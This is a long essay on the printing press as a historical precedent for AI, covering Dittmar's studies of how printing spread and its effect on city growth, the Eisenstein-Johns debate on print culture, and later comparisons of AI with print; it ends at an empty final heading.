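# The printing press as a precedent for AI's economic and social impact

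## How printing spread across Europe, 1450 to 1600

The printing press is one of the most common historical comparisons for artificial intelligence (AI). Both technologies made it much cheaper to produce and share written knowledge, and the effects of printing have unfolded over more than five centuries. People therefore look to the press for clues about how large, fast and predictable the effects of AI will be.

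Around 1450, in Mainz on the Rhine, Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press to use movable type. Movable type means separate cast-metal letters that a printer can arrange into a page, ink, print and reuse. Before Gutenberg's press, scribes copied books by hand.

### Gutenberg's process

A printing shop needed type, ink, a press and paper. Workers first poured molten metal into moulds to make a stock of letters. One or two compositors arranged the letters into pages, one pressman inked them, and another laid the paper on top and pulled the press. After the run, the compositors took the page apart and reused the letters for the next one.

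The hard part of printing was casting the letters. According to Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the metal had to be strong but ductile, hard, free of pores and resistant to corrosion. Each letter also had to keep its faces flat and parallel as it cooled, or it would not sit level with its neighbours. A precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony met these requirements. Gutenberg may not have mastered casting at first. Dittmar cites a computer analysis of a papal bull Gutenberg printed in 1456, which found hundreds of different versions of each letter. This suggests that he was still casting only a few at a time. Other printers may have worked out how to cast type in bulk.

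The remaining parts were easier. Printers developed an oily ink and learned to apply it. Paper was already available because mills had operated in Muslim Spain and Sicily since the tenth century, and by 1450 Nuremberg, Cologne and Basel had them too. Printing required paper, but Dittmar found no significant link between a city being near a paper mill and getting a press.

Printing was cheaper than copying by hand because the type for each page had to be set only once per edition. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) gives the example of the Ripoli press, which in 1483 spent three florins on typesetting for every 20 pages of an edition of Plato. A good scribe in that decade could charge one florin to copy 20 pages. The press spent three times as much, but it got almost 1,000 copies instead of one.

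### The record of diffusion

Economists call the spread of a technology from its first users to others "diffusion". To measure the diffusion of printing, Dittmar used the British Library's catalogue of books printed before 1501, which has 27,873 entries, and added a few presses from two histories of the trade. The study covered every European city that reached 5,000 inhabitants at some point between 1000 and 1800. Between 1450 and 1500, printers established presses in 205 of these 1,811 cities, or 11%. Dittmar calls these 205 "print cities".

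| Territory (20th-century borders) | Print cities | Historic cities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Netherlands | 11 | 60 | 18% |
| Germany | 40 | 245 | 16% |
| Italy | 56 | 406 | 14% |
| France | 39 | 341 | 11% |
| Spain | 24 | 265 | 9% |
| Poland | 3 | 55 | 5% |
| England | 3 | 165 | 2% |
| All 15 territories | 205 | 1,811 | 11% |

The 11% figure somewhat understates how many townspeople lived near a press, because many of the 1,811 places were still small in 1500. Among the cities whose populations Dittmar could track from 1500 to 1600, 30% had adopted printing, and they held 58% of the urban population. But 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had no press in 1500. Busy ports such as Bordeaux, Marseilles and Dublin had none, and neither did inland trading and industrial towns such as Lille and Arras.

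Printing spread quickly for the fifteenth century. Papermaking had taken more than 400 years to spread from Muslim Spain and Sicily to Germany, while printing crossed the Alps in under twenty years. Rome had a press in 1467, Venice in 1469, and Florence, Milan and Bologna in 1471, according to Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*. On average, cities that adopted printing got their first press in 1476.

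Printing spread slowly by modern standards. Fifty years after the first press appeared in Mainz, nearly nine in ten European cities still lacked one. Smartphones, by comparison, reached most adults in rich countries in about a decade.

Not every press lasted. Dittmar and Seabold, who identify firms from the printers' names in books, found active firms in only 83 cities in 1500. This is well below the 205 given above, probably because some early printers had moved on or failed and because some books do not name their printer. They found active firms in 122 cities in 1525, 150 in 1550 and 188 in 1575, so printing was still reaching new places more than a century after Gutenberg.

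### What held printing back

In the 1450s only a handful of men in Mainz knew how to cast type, and they tried to keep the method secret. When one of Gutenberg's early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the dead man's house to take a press apart before the heirs could get hold of it. The method spread anyway, through people who had learned it. Almost all the printers who set up presses across Europe before 1500 were Germans, and most had trained under Gutenberg and his partners or under someone who had. Nobody published a usable account of typecasting until Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia* in 1540. A city far from Mainz was therefore less likely to get a press early, whatever its other advantages, and Dittmar uses this fact to test whether printing made cities grow.

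Printers who could not cast type had to buy it, and a full set of equipment cost 250 to 600 livres in the early 1500s. A Paris craftsman would have needed 4 to 10 years to earn that much. Paper was also expensive, and the printer had to pay for all of it before selling any copies.

Most printers needed a backer, in a period when formal banking had barely begun and credit came mainly from merchants. Some printers wandered from town to town looking for one, and who agreed to back them was partly luck. Two professors at the Sorbonne brought the first press to Paris as a non-commercial project, and workers from that press opened the city's first commercial shop some years later. A printer who had found money and customers in one place had little reason to risk moving to a bigger one. This partly explains why large ports missed out on printing while smaller towns did not.

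Besides money and type, a printing shop needed the right ink, skilled pressmen, and a master who was a mechanic but could also judge and edit texts, often in several languages. A failure in any one of these spoiled the product. Economists call this an O-ring process, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Such a technology is hard to copy even for people who have most of the necessary skills and materials.

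Transport costs slowed the spread of books more than the spread of presses. Books were heavy, and damp ruined them. In the late 1500s, contracts between printers in Lyon and Poitiers allowed for the journey of about 360 kilometres to add 20% to the sale price. Carriage and insurance for one shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. A Strasbourg printer who noticed local interest in a Wittenberg book would usually reprint it rather than send for copies. High transport costs gave each town a reason to want its own press, but they also shrank the market any one press could count on.

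Much of the benefit of a printing press stayed in the city that had it. Some of this benefit was a spillover, meaning that it reached people other than those who bought and sold printed works. Scholars, merchants and craftsmen met in printers' workshops, and presses drew booksellers, translators and students to a town. Pamphlets, price lists and other small jobs made up much of what printers produced, and these travelled even less than bound books did.

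Regulation hardly affected the spread of printing in its first fifty years. Printing was a new occupation, so existing guild rules did not cover it, and the historians Dittmar cites agree that anyone with the means could enter the trade. Most cities had no press because too few people could build and run one, and too few were willing to pay for it. After 1517, some cities restricted religious printing in response to the Reformation.

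### Book prices

In the usual account, which Dittmar relied on in 2011, book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500 and much more slowly after that. In the Dutch series behind this account, prices were a third of their pre-Gutenberg level in 1500 and a sixth in 1800. In an English series, prices fell by 75% up to 1530 and then leveled off.

Dittmar's later work casts doubt on the second half of that story. The 2019 paper estimates the price trend from 1,474 sales of printed books between 1460 and 1618. The largest group of prices comes from Hernando Colón, the son of Christopher Columbus, who bought books in 41 cities and recorded the price, place and date of each purchase. The cost of 200 printed pages fell from close to 100 days of a labourer's wages in the 1460s to less than one day's wages by 1600. Prices fell on average by 2.4% a year, or 1.8% after Dittmar allows for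 format, illustration, subject and the price of paper, and the pace did not change significantly in the middle or late 1500s.

The two accounts agree about the early decades, since a fall of 2.4% a year compounds to roughly 70% over fifty years. They differ after 1500, when the same rate would lower prices by another 90% over a century. The new figures deserve more weight because they are prices that buyers paid. The English series is based on valuations of dead people's estates and doesn't account for the kind of book, and the Dutch series is estimated from input costs using an assumed formula.

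If prices did keep falling, the machine alone cannot explain it, because printing technology barely changed between 1500 and 1800.

### Competition between printers

One candidate is competition, which Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold studied in *New media and competition* (2019). They assembled records of more than 295,000 publications printed in some 200 European cities between 1454 and 1600, and worked out which firms were active in each city and year.

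Most cities with printing had only one or two firms. According to the 2017 draft, about 40% had one and another 20% or so had two. Where a city had several, they often colluded. In 1480 the two biggest printers in Venice, Nicholas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, formed a syndicate with several smaller shops. Together the two men had produced a third of the city's publications in the previous decade. Both died within a year, and the syndicate collapsed.

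Dittmar and Seabold compared years within the same city and decade, such as Munich in the 1520s, because local demand had little time to change but a firm might open or close. Comparing cities with many printers to cities with few would be misleading, because printers go where readers are. They also used the deaths of printers as an instrumental variable, meaning here an event that changes the number of competing firms but affects output only through that change. A master printer's death weakened his firm, broke up agreements with rivals and gave newcomers an opening. Dittmar's earlier study of more than 7,000 firms, *New Media, Competition and Growth* (2015), supports this. It found that the dead man's firm produced much less, but new printers moved in and the city's total output rose.

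When one more firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25%, and by more if the newcomer ended a monopoly, the two researchers reported in a summary for the LSE Business Review. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) adds that the fall took place within a decade. The 2017 draft estimates that an extra firm led to about 2.9 more publications a year, based on comparisons between years within a city and decade. Using printers' deaths as the instrument raises the estimate to 3.6 with deaths over the past ten years, or 6.9 with deaths over the past two. All three estimates are positive, but they vary so widely that the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

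Competition also changed what people could read. Printers who could no longer profit by competing on price looked for something their rivals did not sell. Some printed merchants' manuals, which were handbooks of commercial arithmetic, bookkeeping and payment methods, and 1,151 of these appeared between 1474 and 1600. The death of a printer who specialised in manuals brought new manual printers into the city, while the deaths of other printers did not. Printers also turned to religious controversy. German cities where several printers were competing just before 1517 later printed more Protestant works than cities with only one. Printers did not always publish these works from conviction, since some published both Luther and the papal condemnation of him in the same year.

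The sociologist Paul Starr told Axios that the research leaves out the political and cultural setting, including censorship, the guilds and how many people could read. The objection about guilds is weak because guild rules did not cover printing. Censorship is a fairer concern after 1517, and the research partly avoids it by measuring competition before then. Literacy is harder to dismiss. It changes too slowly to distort a comparison between two years in the same city, but an extra printer in a town where few people could read would presumably have had fewer customers to compete for.

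## Dittmar's test of whether printing made cities grow

Historians often rank printing among the most important inventions. John Roberts described its effect on the spread of knowledge as "dwarfing in scale anything which had occurred since the invention of writing". But economists who looked for an economic effect in national figures found almost none. In 2001 the economic historian Gregory Clark called printing's effect on overall productivity "unmeasurably small", because books were a tiny part of the economy and people bought only modestly more of them as prices fell.

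Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, also doubted that printing was enough by itself, since otherwise the Industrial Revolution might have happened in the sixteenth century. In Mokyr's account, the press reached its full potential only in the eighteenth century, when more people could read and when libraries, learned societies and technical magazines gave them access to useful knowledge.

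Dittmar compares this puzzle to the productivity paradox, in which a new technology's benefits don't appear in national productivity figures. Computers are the usual example, since economists found no sign of their benefits in those figures until the mid-1990s. Clark's argument about printing covers only the gains within the book trade and leaves out spillovers, such as the gain to an apprentice whose master learned bookkeeping from a printed manual. In a 2011 study, Dittmar looked for these spillovers by testing whether cities with presses grew faster than similar cities without them.

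### Why Dittmar used population

Income figures for individual cities do not exist for this period. Wage records survive for only 20 cities, and only eight of those go back to the early 1400s. All eight had a press by 1500, so their wages cannot be compared with wages in cities without a press.

Population figures cover hundreds of cities and give some indication of prosperity. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants. Except for political capitals, the cities that drew migrants were generally those where trade was doing well.

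Clark's later book, *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), gives another reason to look at population. Clark argues that before 1800 better technology led to more people, and that this kept income per person from rising for long. If so, even a very useful invention would have had little lasting effect on income per person.

### How a press could help a city

Dittmar's explanation starts with merchants, because trade brought cities more wealth than manufacturing did. Merchants who traded over long distances had to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits among partners, and printed textbooks taught these skills. The earliest known one is the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, whose author explained that young people planning to go into trade had often asked for it. Luca Pacioli published the first description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, and merchants' manuals then spread the method.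 Some manuals also had tables of interest, tariffs and transport costs, so readers could look up answers instead of calculating them.

Cheap schoolbooks helped people outside the merchant class too. Thomas Platter, who was penniless and started school at 18, worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books. He taught himself Greek and Hebrew and became a schoolmaster, a professor and eventually a printer.

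All this would make print cities grow faster than other cities only if much of the benefit stayed local. High transport costs and the contacts people made in printers' workshops both kept it local. Library collections also suggest that books tended to stay near where they were printed. The Bavarian State Library in Munich, which has the largest collection of fifteenth-century books, holds a much smaller share of the output of distant cities than of nearby ones. The pattern is the same for books in Latin, so language doesn't explain it.

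Much early printing was religious, which is a difficulty for this account. Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022), in *Technology of cultural transmission I*, argue that theories about technical knowledge cannot explain this. They suggest that religious books also helped the economy, by teaching moral rules that made it easier to trust people in large markets. Dittmar thinks religious works were less likely to produce spillovers, although affordable ones encouraged people to learn to read. City growth alone doesn't show which kind of book mattered. Dittmar and Seabold later found that cities that printed more business-education books tended to grow more, which supports the commercial explanation more directly.

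### Comparing cities with and without presses

Dittmar measures growth in log points. A city that grows by *x* log points multiplies its population by *e* to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.718. Growth of 0.10 log points is about 11%, and growth of 0.70 log points roughly doubles a city's population.

Between 1500 and 1600, print cities outgrew other cities by 0.20 log points on average. The gap was 0.51 in Spain but only 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy, which together had nearly half the print cities. In the Netherlands, where there was war for much of the century, print cities grew more slowly than the others.

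Cities with presses differed from other cities in many ways, so Dittmar used a regression to compare cities that were otherwise alike. It controlled for each city's country, its population in 1500, whether it was a capital, port, university town or former Roman settlement, and whether it was on a navigable river. It also included an index of how well regional institutions protected property.

With these controls, print cities grew by an extra 0.19 log points between 1500 and 1600, so a print city ended the century about 21% larger than a similar city that had started at the same size. Being an Atlantic port added 0.34 log points and being a capital added 0.95, while having a university made almost no difference.

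Printers might have chosen cities that were already growing quickly. To check this, Dittmar ran the same comparison for 1400 to 1500 and found an advantage of 0.07 log points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.08, so the true advantage before 1500 could have been as large as 0.19. However, part of the 0.07 could be an early effect of the press, since cities adopted printing in 1476 on average.

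Dittmar also tracked 202 cities with population figures for every century from 1300 to 1800 and compared each city's growth with its own earlier growth. In this comparison, print cities grew 0.34 log points more than other cities in 1500–1600. Their advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant in the next two centuries.

Dittmar calculated how much of all city growth came from printing by combining the effect of a press (0.19), the share of cities that had one (135 of 495) and the average growth of all cities (0.27 log points).

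0.19 × (135 ÷ 495) ÷ 0.27 ≈ 19%

Dittmar reports 18%, and the difference comes from rounding. The calculation assumes that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them.

### Using distance from Mainz

A regression can only control for measured differences between cities. A city with unusually enterprising merchants might have attracted a printer and also grown quickly for reasons unrelated to printing. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, found that mechanical clocks helped printing spread, which suggests that cities that adopted the press early may already have had more technical skill. Dittmar had checked one sign of such skill and found that, in German-speaking areas, cities near metalworking districts were no more likely to get a press.

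Dittmar addressed the wider problem by using distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, since cities nearer Mainz were more likely to get a press early. If distance from Mainz had no effect on growth except through printing, any link between distance and growth must be due to printing.

The calculation has two steps:

1. **Distance and presses.** An increase of one unit in the logarithm of distance lowered the probability that a city had a press by 0.06. This means that doubling the distance lowered it by about 4 percentage points.
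2. **Distance and growth.** The same increase in distance lowered growth between 1500 and 1600 by 0.03 log points.

If a 0.06 lower chance of having a press reduced a city's growth by 0.03 log points, then having a press raised growth by 0.03 ÷ 0.06, or about 0.5 log points. Dittmar's more exact estimate is 0.58, equivalent to 78 percentage points of extra growth. The standard error is 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.15. A press might have made almost no difference, or it might have more than tripled a city's size relative to similar cities.

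Dittmar then repeated the calculation using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, to check whether distance from any major city would give the same result as distance from Mainz. None of the five gave a significant result. Some of the estimates were absurd, such as −14.25 log points for Paris, which would mean that a press nearly emptied a city. This is probably because distance from Paris is a poor predictor of which cities had presses. The results distinguish Mainz from the other five cities, but they cannot show that distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing.

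Dittmar also checked whether cities near Mainz were already growing faster before printing. Between 1400 and 1500, the estimated effect of distance from Mainz on growth was −0.05. Dittmar treats this as no effect because it is not statistically significant. But it is larger than the −0.03 for the following century, and it is insignificant only because it is less precise. An earlier version of the paper, which compared cities within the same country, estimated an effect in the opposite direction, also not statistically significant. The growth figures before 1500 are too noisy to show whether cities near Mainz were already growing faster.

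### A challenge to the method

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, knew of no earlier paper that re-examined the research using distance from Mainz. Zhao objects on historical grounds that printing had reached more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries by 1480. A city that wanted a press by 1500 could have found a printer much closer than Mainz.

Zhao also objects that distance from almost any point on a map will be correlated with many other things that vary by place, because neighbouring places tend to be alike. Zhao demonstrated this using research on the spread of Protestantism that relied on distance from Luther's Wittenberg. Distance from 24 out of 25 other locations also predicted which cities became Protestant. Being close to Rome or Vienna, both centres of Catholic power, seemed to make a city *more* likely to become Protestant. In simulations where an outcome depended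 only on distance from one point, distance from a different, randomly chosen point appeared statistically significant 94% of the time.

The case for using distance from Mainz is stronger than the case for using distance from Wittenberg. Printers anywhere could reprint a pamphlet by Luther as soon as they had a copy, but until 1540 people had to learn typecasting from someone who already knew it. Dittmar's tests with other cities also suggest that distance from just any city would not give the same result. But neither point answers Zhao's objection about 1480. Zhao raises another problem that applies to Dittmar's calculation, which controls for latitude and longitude. These already determine a city's distance from Mainz, so it is unclear what the separate effect of distance means. The 0.58 estimate is therefore much less secure than the 0.19 estimate, which does not use distance.

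### Why the range is so wide

Dittmar concludes that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of city growth from 1500 to 1600. The lower figure uses the 0.19 estimate and the upper figure uses 0.58. Putting 0.58 into the formula above gives 59%, so the 68% presumably reflects the different set of 410 cities behind that estimate. The range covers only the difference between the two methods and leaves out each estimate's margin of error, though 0.19 falls well within the margin around 0.58.

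Dittmar suggests two reasons why the second estimate might really be higher. First, recording only whether a city had a press is a crude measure. Cities near Mainz may also have developed a richer print culture, the habits of reading, writing, checking and storing knowledge that historians link to printed books. In that case, 0.58 includes the effect of that culture as well as of having a press. Second, the cities near Mainz may have had the most to gain from printing. This seemed plausible in Italy, where northern cities were closer to Mainz and arguably had better institutions than southern ones. But when Dittmar left Italy out, the estimate rose to 0.67.

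| Estimate of the print-city advantage, 1500–1600 | Cities | Log points | Standard error | Extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with controls | 495 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Cities tracked from 1300 to 1800 | 202 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Tracked cities: ports only | 45 | 1.39 | 0.42 | 301% |
| Tracked cities: all others | 157 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 11% |
| Distance from Mainz as instrument | 410 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 78% |

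### Ports, timing and migration

Ports account for most of the measured effect. Among the 45 ports that Dittmar tracked, those with presses grew by 1.39 log points more than similar ports without them, which would make them about four times as large. In the other 157 cities, the advantage was 0.10 log points and not statistically significant.

This fits the idea that printing helped mainly through trade, since ports had the most use for commercial skills. But only 16 of the ports had presses, so a few unusual cities could have strongly influenced the result. Leaving out English cities did not change Dittmar's findings, so London was not solely responsible. The growth of Atlantic trade could also explain the result, but Atlantic ports had no clear advantage over other ports once Dittmar took printing into account. Of the 83 print cities in this comparison, 67 were not ports, and there is no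 clear evidence that a press helped them.

The study also cannot show how long the benefits took to arrive, because its source gives city populations only once every 100 years. A press set up in 1476 could have started to affect growth soon after 1500 or only near 1600, and the data would look the same. Zhao also notes that population data for this period are often unreliable or incomplete.

The benefits may have grown over time. In *Language, Knowledge and Growth*, Binzel, Link and Ramachandran found that the share of titles in everyday languages instead of Latin rose from around 30% in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600. The range of authors and subjects available in cities widened too. A shopkeeper who could not read Latin would have had much more use for a local press in 1550 than in 1480.

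Finally, faster growth in print cities need not mean more growth overall. Suppose a press attracted 500 people who would otherwise have moved to a neighbouring town. The difference between the two towns would grow by 1,000, but the total number of people living in towns would stay the same. Dittmar cites evidence that presses did not hold back other cities, but if they did, the 18% figure is too high. Either way, the figure is a share of city growth, not economic growth, so Dittmar's result is compatible with Clark's view that printing had little effect on national productivity.

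### What would have to be true of AI

Dittmar could detect the effect of printing because much of the benefit stayed near the press. AI companies deliver their services over the internet, so a business in a small town can use the same model as one in a large city. If the benefits of AI are as widespread as access to it, comparing cities would show little difference even if the total benefit were very large.

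AI could make some cities grow faster in the way Dittmar describes only if something that makes it more useful stayed local, most likely know-how. Mokyr points out that even in the eighteenth century, much practical knowledge was never written down and spread only when skilled workers moved. People who are good at using AI might likewise teach mainly their colleagues and others nearby. But users anywhere can ask an AI system how to use it, which would weaken this effect.

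People would also have to learn from AI. A merchant who worked through a commercial arithmetic textbook kept the skill and could teach it to an apprentice or take it to another firm. A merchant who has AI do the calculations may save just as much time but have no skill to pass on. Part of the gain also goes in fees to a company that may be in another country.

The pattern in ports could apply to AI more easily, because it depends less on distance. Printing seems to have helped most where people already had a profitable use for the skills it helped them learn. If AI works the same way, the largest differences may be between industries or firms, and a study of cities could miss them.

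## How print changed learning and belief, and whether AI does the same

Most comparisons between printing and AI assume that printing changed what people knew or believed, which city populations cannot show. The best-known case for this assumption is *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, in which the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein (1979) argued that printing reshaped the Renaissance and helped cause both the Protestant Reformation and modern science. When she began her research in the 1960s, she could not find any book that surveyed the consequences of printing.

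Eisenstein's claim is narrower than many people who cite it assume. She wrote mainly about Latin-reading scholars and professionals in Western Europe during the first two centuries of printing. They already had books, and she wanted to know how their work changed when the books were printed. She treated the spread of reading among ordinary people as a secondary subject. She also rejected single-cause explanations.

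### Eisenstein's six features of print culture

| Feature | What printing changed |
|---|---|
| Dissemination | A scholar could consult many more books, and so compare writers who disagreed. |
| Standardization | Readers in different places had nearly identical texts, maps and diagrams, and could refer each other to the same page. |
| Reorganization | Printers and editors added title pages, indexes and alphabetical order, which made books easier to search. |
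| Data collection | Readers sent in corrections and new observations, and editors used them in later editions. |
| Preservation | A text in hundreds of copies was more likely to survive fire, damp and war. |
| Amplification and reinforcement | Writers repeated one another, so the same ideas and stereotypes reached a reader many times. |

Eisenstein gave preservation special importance. She used the term "typographical fixity" for the stability a text gains when many matching copies exist.

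A table of star positions illustrates why matching copies matter. Suppose the table has 1,000 entries and each scribe miscopies 1% of them. The first copy will have about 10 errors. If each new copy is made from the previous one, the tenth will have about 96, because only 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of the entries will still be right. Scribes working from other copies will make different mistakes. An astronomer in Kraków who finds an error can correct one manuscript, but this doesn't help anyone using another copy.

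A compositor might also make 10 errors, but they will be the same 10 in all 500 printed copies. Readers can then correct the table together:

1. The astronomer in Kraków observes a star and finds that its position on page 40 is wrong.
2. The astronomer writes to the printer, giving the page and line.
3. An astronomer in Lisbon, who has the same number on the same page, checks the report with a new observation.
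4. The printer changes the entry in the next edition, and everyone who buys that edition gets the correction.

Resetting the type for a new edition can introduce mistakes, but if readers catch errors faster than compositors add them, each edition is better than the last. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius improved his atlas in roughly this way. After its first printing in Antwerp in 1570, he asked readers for corrections and better maps, and used what they sent in later editions.

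Eisenstein thought this process helped explain the rise of modern astronomy. Other historians had pointed out that astronomers gained no revolutionary new data until half a century after Copernicus died in 1543. Eisenstein replied, in a passage in the reading note *Typographical fixity*, that printing had already transformed the data available to readers during Copernicus's lifetime. Scholars first reproduced ancient Greek work on the planets, geography and chronology, and soon surpassed it. Their successors could build on the published results instead of hunting for scattered fragments.

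### Were printed books reliable?

The star-table example holds only if the copies match and readers can tell a good edition from a bad one. The historian Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early readers could not count on either.

Johns writes in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* that early printers did not feel bound to follow an author's copy letter by letter, so authors who wanted control had to supervise the printing themselves. Piracy was also common. By about 1525, unauthorised printers were producing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers. Printing could also multiply a single mistake. In 1631, the English king's official Bible printer left "not" out of the seventh commandment, which then read "Thou shalt commit adultery".

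Eisenstein used the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe as one of her examples of what printing did for science, and Johns uses the same case against her. According to The Austin Chronicle's review of Johns's *The Nature of the Book*, Tycho printed his observations at his own castle and delivered them by hand to noblemen and universities. His books were reliable because he controlled every step, which few other authors could do.

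Johns (2006), reviewing a book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, argues that communities achieved uniform texts and that the press was only one ingredient. McKitterick studied early printed books and found that printing introduced a great deal of variation. In his account, many of the effects associated with Gutenberg did not fully develop until the nineteenth century. Trust in books grew partly out of law and business practice. After England ended government licensing of books in 1695, for example, copyright later took over licensing's role of keeping the trade stable and identifying pirated editions.

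Eisenstein and Johns debated these questions in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, in an exchange that Cherry Williams (2004) summarises in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*. Eisenstein thought that the two agreed more than reviewers had suggested, but she accused Johns of treating the change from manuscript to print as inconsequential. She also accused him of confusing the arrival of printing shops in the 1400s with the industrialisation of printing 400 years later. Johns replied that the beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history, and that he wanted to supplement her book rather than replace it. He argued that knowledge was preserved by "printing put to use in particular ways".

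Eisenstein's complaint about timing has some merit, because most of Johns's examples come from England in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when readers had begun to expect more of printed books. It is fairer to compare a book printed in 1480 with a manuscript from 1440, and even a careless edition gave 500 people nearly the same text to argue about. But Johns's evidence does show that printing did not automatically make books accurate.

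Peter Stallybrass, a literary scholar and historian of the book, accepts that Eisenstein's thesis has problems but thinks her main claim, that printing had revolutionary effects, is even stronger than she realised. In his view, it is a mistake to look only at books. Printers print sheets of paper, and many of those sheets were forms for people to fill in by hand. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, certificates in which the Church forgave sins, with blanks for the buyer's name and the date. In 1499–1500 one printer produced 142,950 of them for the monastery of Montserrat in Spain. The English government soon used similar forms to collect taxes.

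Johns's doubts about accuracy matter less for these forms, since a one-page text is easy to check. Their authority still came from an institution, because an indulgence was worthless unless the Church backed it.

Eisenstein's claim that printing produced far more copies at far lower cost has held up best, and none of these historians disputes it. Printing also made matching copies and steady correction possible, but people had to organise both.

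### The Reformation and the religious wars

In 1517, Luther wrote his 95 Theses against the sale of indulgences, after the preacher Johann Tetzel came to sell them locally. Tetzel's indulgences were printed forms, so the Church was using the press on a large scale before Luther did. Someone who watched printers turn out indulgences in 1500 might well have expected printing to strengthen the papacy.

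Luther's supporters soon made more effective use of print. Competition between German printers helped them, and so did piracy, because an unauthorised Bible with mistakes still carried Luther's translation to readers his own printers could not reach.

Printing was not necessary for a religious revolt. The followers of Jan Hus in Bohemia broke with Rome and defeated several crusades in the 1420s and early 1430s, before Gutenberg had a press. But their movement stayed mostly in Bohemia, while Luther's spread across much of northern Europe within a generation. This fits Eisenstein's view that printing was one cause among several.

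The split in the Church contributed to civil war in France from 1562, the Dutch revolt against Spain from 1568 and the Thirty Years' War in Germany from 1618. The economist Tyler Cowen, who compares AI to printing, counts the religious wars among the harms of the press. Printing's share of the blame is uncertain, because rulers also fought over territory, taxes and succession.

German and Dutch cities with presses grew little or no faster than those without, and Dittmar suggests that war offset the benefits of printing there. War could explain this only if it hurt cities with presses more than cities without them. The explanation is plausible for the Netherlands, where fighting lasted for decades, but weaker for Germany, whose most destructive religious war began after 1600. Italian cities with presses had an equally small advantage, even though Italy had no religious war.

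### Did print "democratize knowledge"?

In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025) disputes each part of the title's claim, which AI's supporters often repeat when they say that AI will do something similar. A press was useless without paper, transport and people who could already read. Selling more of a product does not give anyone political power, so "democratized" is the wrong word. Printed words are also not the same as knowledge, since much of what printers sold was nonsense and people learn many things without reading.

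Drimmer's point about paper and transport barely weakens the argument that printing widened access, because Europe had paper, roads and readers before 1450, yet books became dramatically cheaper only after Gutenberg. Drimmer's other two objections are stronger. Eisenstein's evidence concerns scholars, who already had status, and cheap printing spread religious abuse as easily as it spread arithmetic. The number of people who use a chatbot is likewise a poor measure of how much they learn from it.

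### Distilling human thought

In *The Age of AI* (2021), Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher linked AI to printing and the Enlightenment. In their 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, they argue that AI reverses what the press did, because it distils the human thought that printing multiplied.

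They argue that scholars after Gutenberg could publish their findings for others to repeat, so knowledge grew in steps that people could test and teach. ChatGPT draws on an enormous amount of existing text and gives an answer without those steps, so people may gain knowledge without understanding it. To illustrate the risk, they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views about technology. One had a real title but the wrong date, and ChatGPT had invented the rest.

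Their account of printing leaves out the difficulties Johns describes. Early readers could not test most of what they read, and reliable ways of telling good books from bad took centuries to develop. References invented by AI may be an early problem of the same kind. Many AI systems now search the web and link to their sources, which makes their answers easier to check.

A more lasting difference is that a chatbot's answers are not fixed the way printed text is. Two people who ask the same question can get different answers, and The Wall Street Journal essay notes that a small change in wording can drastically alter the result. If the astronomer in Kraków gets a wrong star position from a chatbot, the astronomer in Lisbon may get the right one or a different wrong one, and they have no shared page to check. A company can collect complaints and train a better model, but its users cannot see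 which errors it has removed or added. Once the company withdraws the old model, nobody outside the company can repeat the original exchange.

### AI as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues see a closer likeness between AI and print. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they argue that large models are a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries are, and are not intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants.

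The paper also compares large models to markets. A price compresses information about supply and demand into one number and loses the details. A large model also loses details when it compresses text, but it can rearrange what it keeps, for instance by turning a plain argument into an elaborate metaphor. Such models tend to be most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, so they could make culture more uniform. This resembles the amplification in Eisenstein's list, in which readers repeatedly met the same ideas.

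Farrell and colleagues add that editors, peer review and libel law eventually limited the harm print could do, and that people had to fight for these institutions. This is the best-supported part of the comparison, because it agrees with Johns's evidence about how books became trustworthy.

William Benzon rejects the comparison for a different reason. In *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), he argues that the press spread ideas but did not produce them. Benzon and the linguist David Hays give the larger role to calculation with Arabic numerals, which Europeans began to adopt in the thirteenth century. Anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the same answer. They think this helped people imagine nature as a machine with fixed rules and test theories by checking whether different observers got the same result.

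Spreading ideas and producing them are hard to separate in practice, even though a press cannot print a book that nobody has written. Printed textbooks such as the *Treviso Arithmetic* taught the methods that Benzon credits, and a scholar with two conflicting star tables had a reason to look at the sky.

### When AI produces new results

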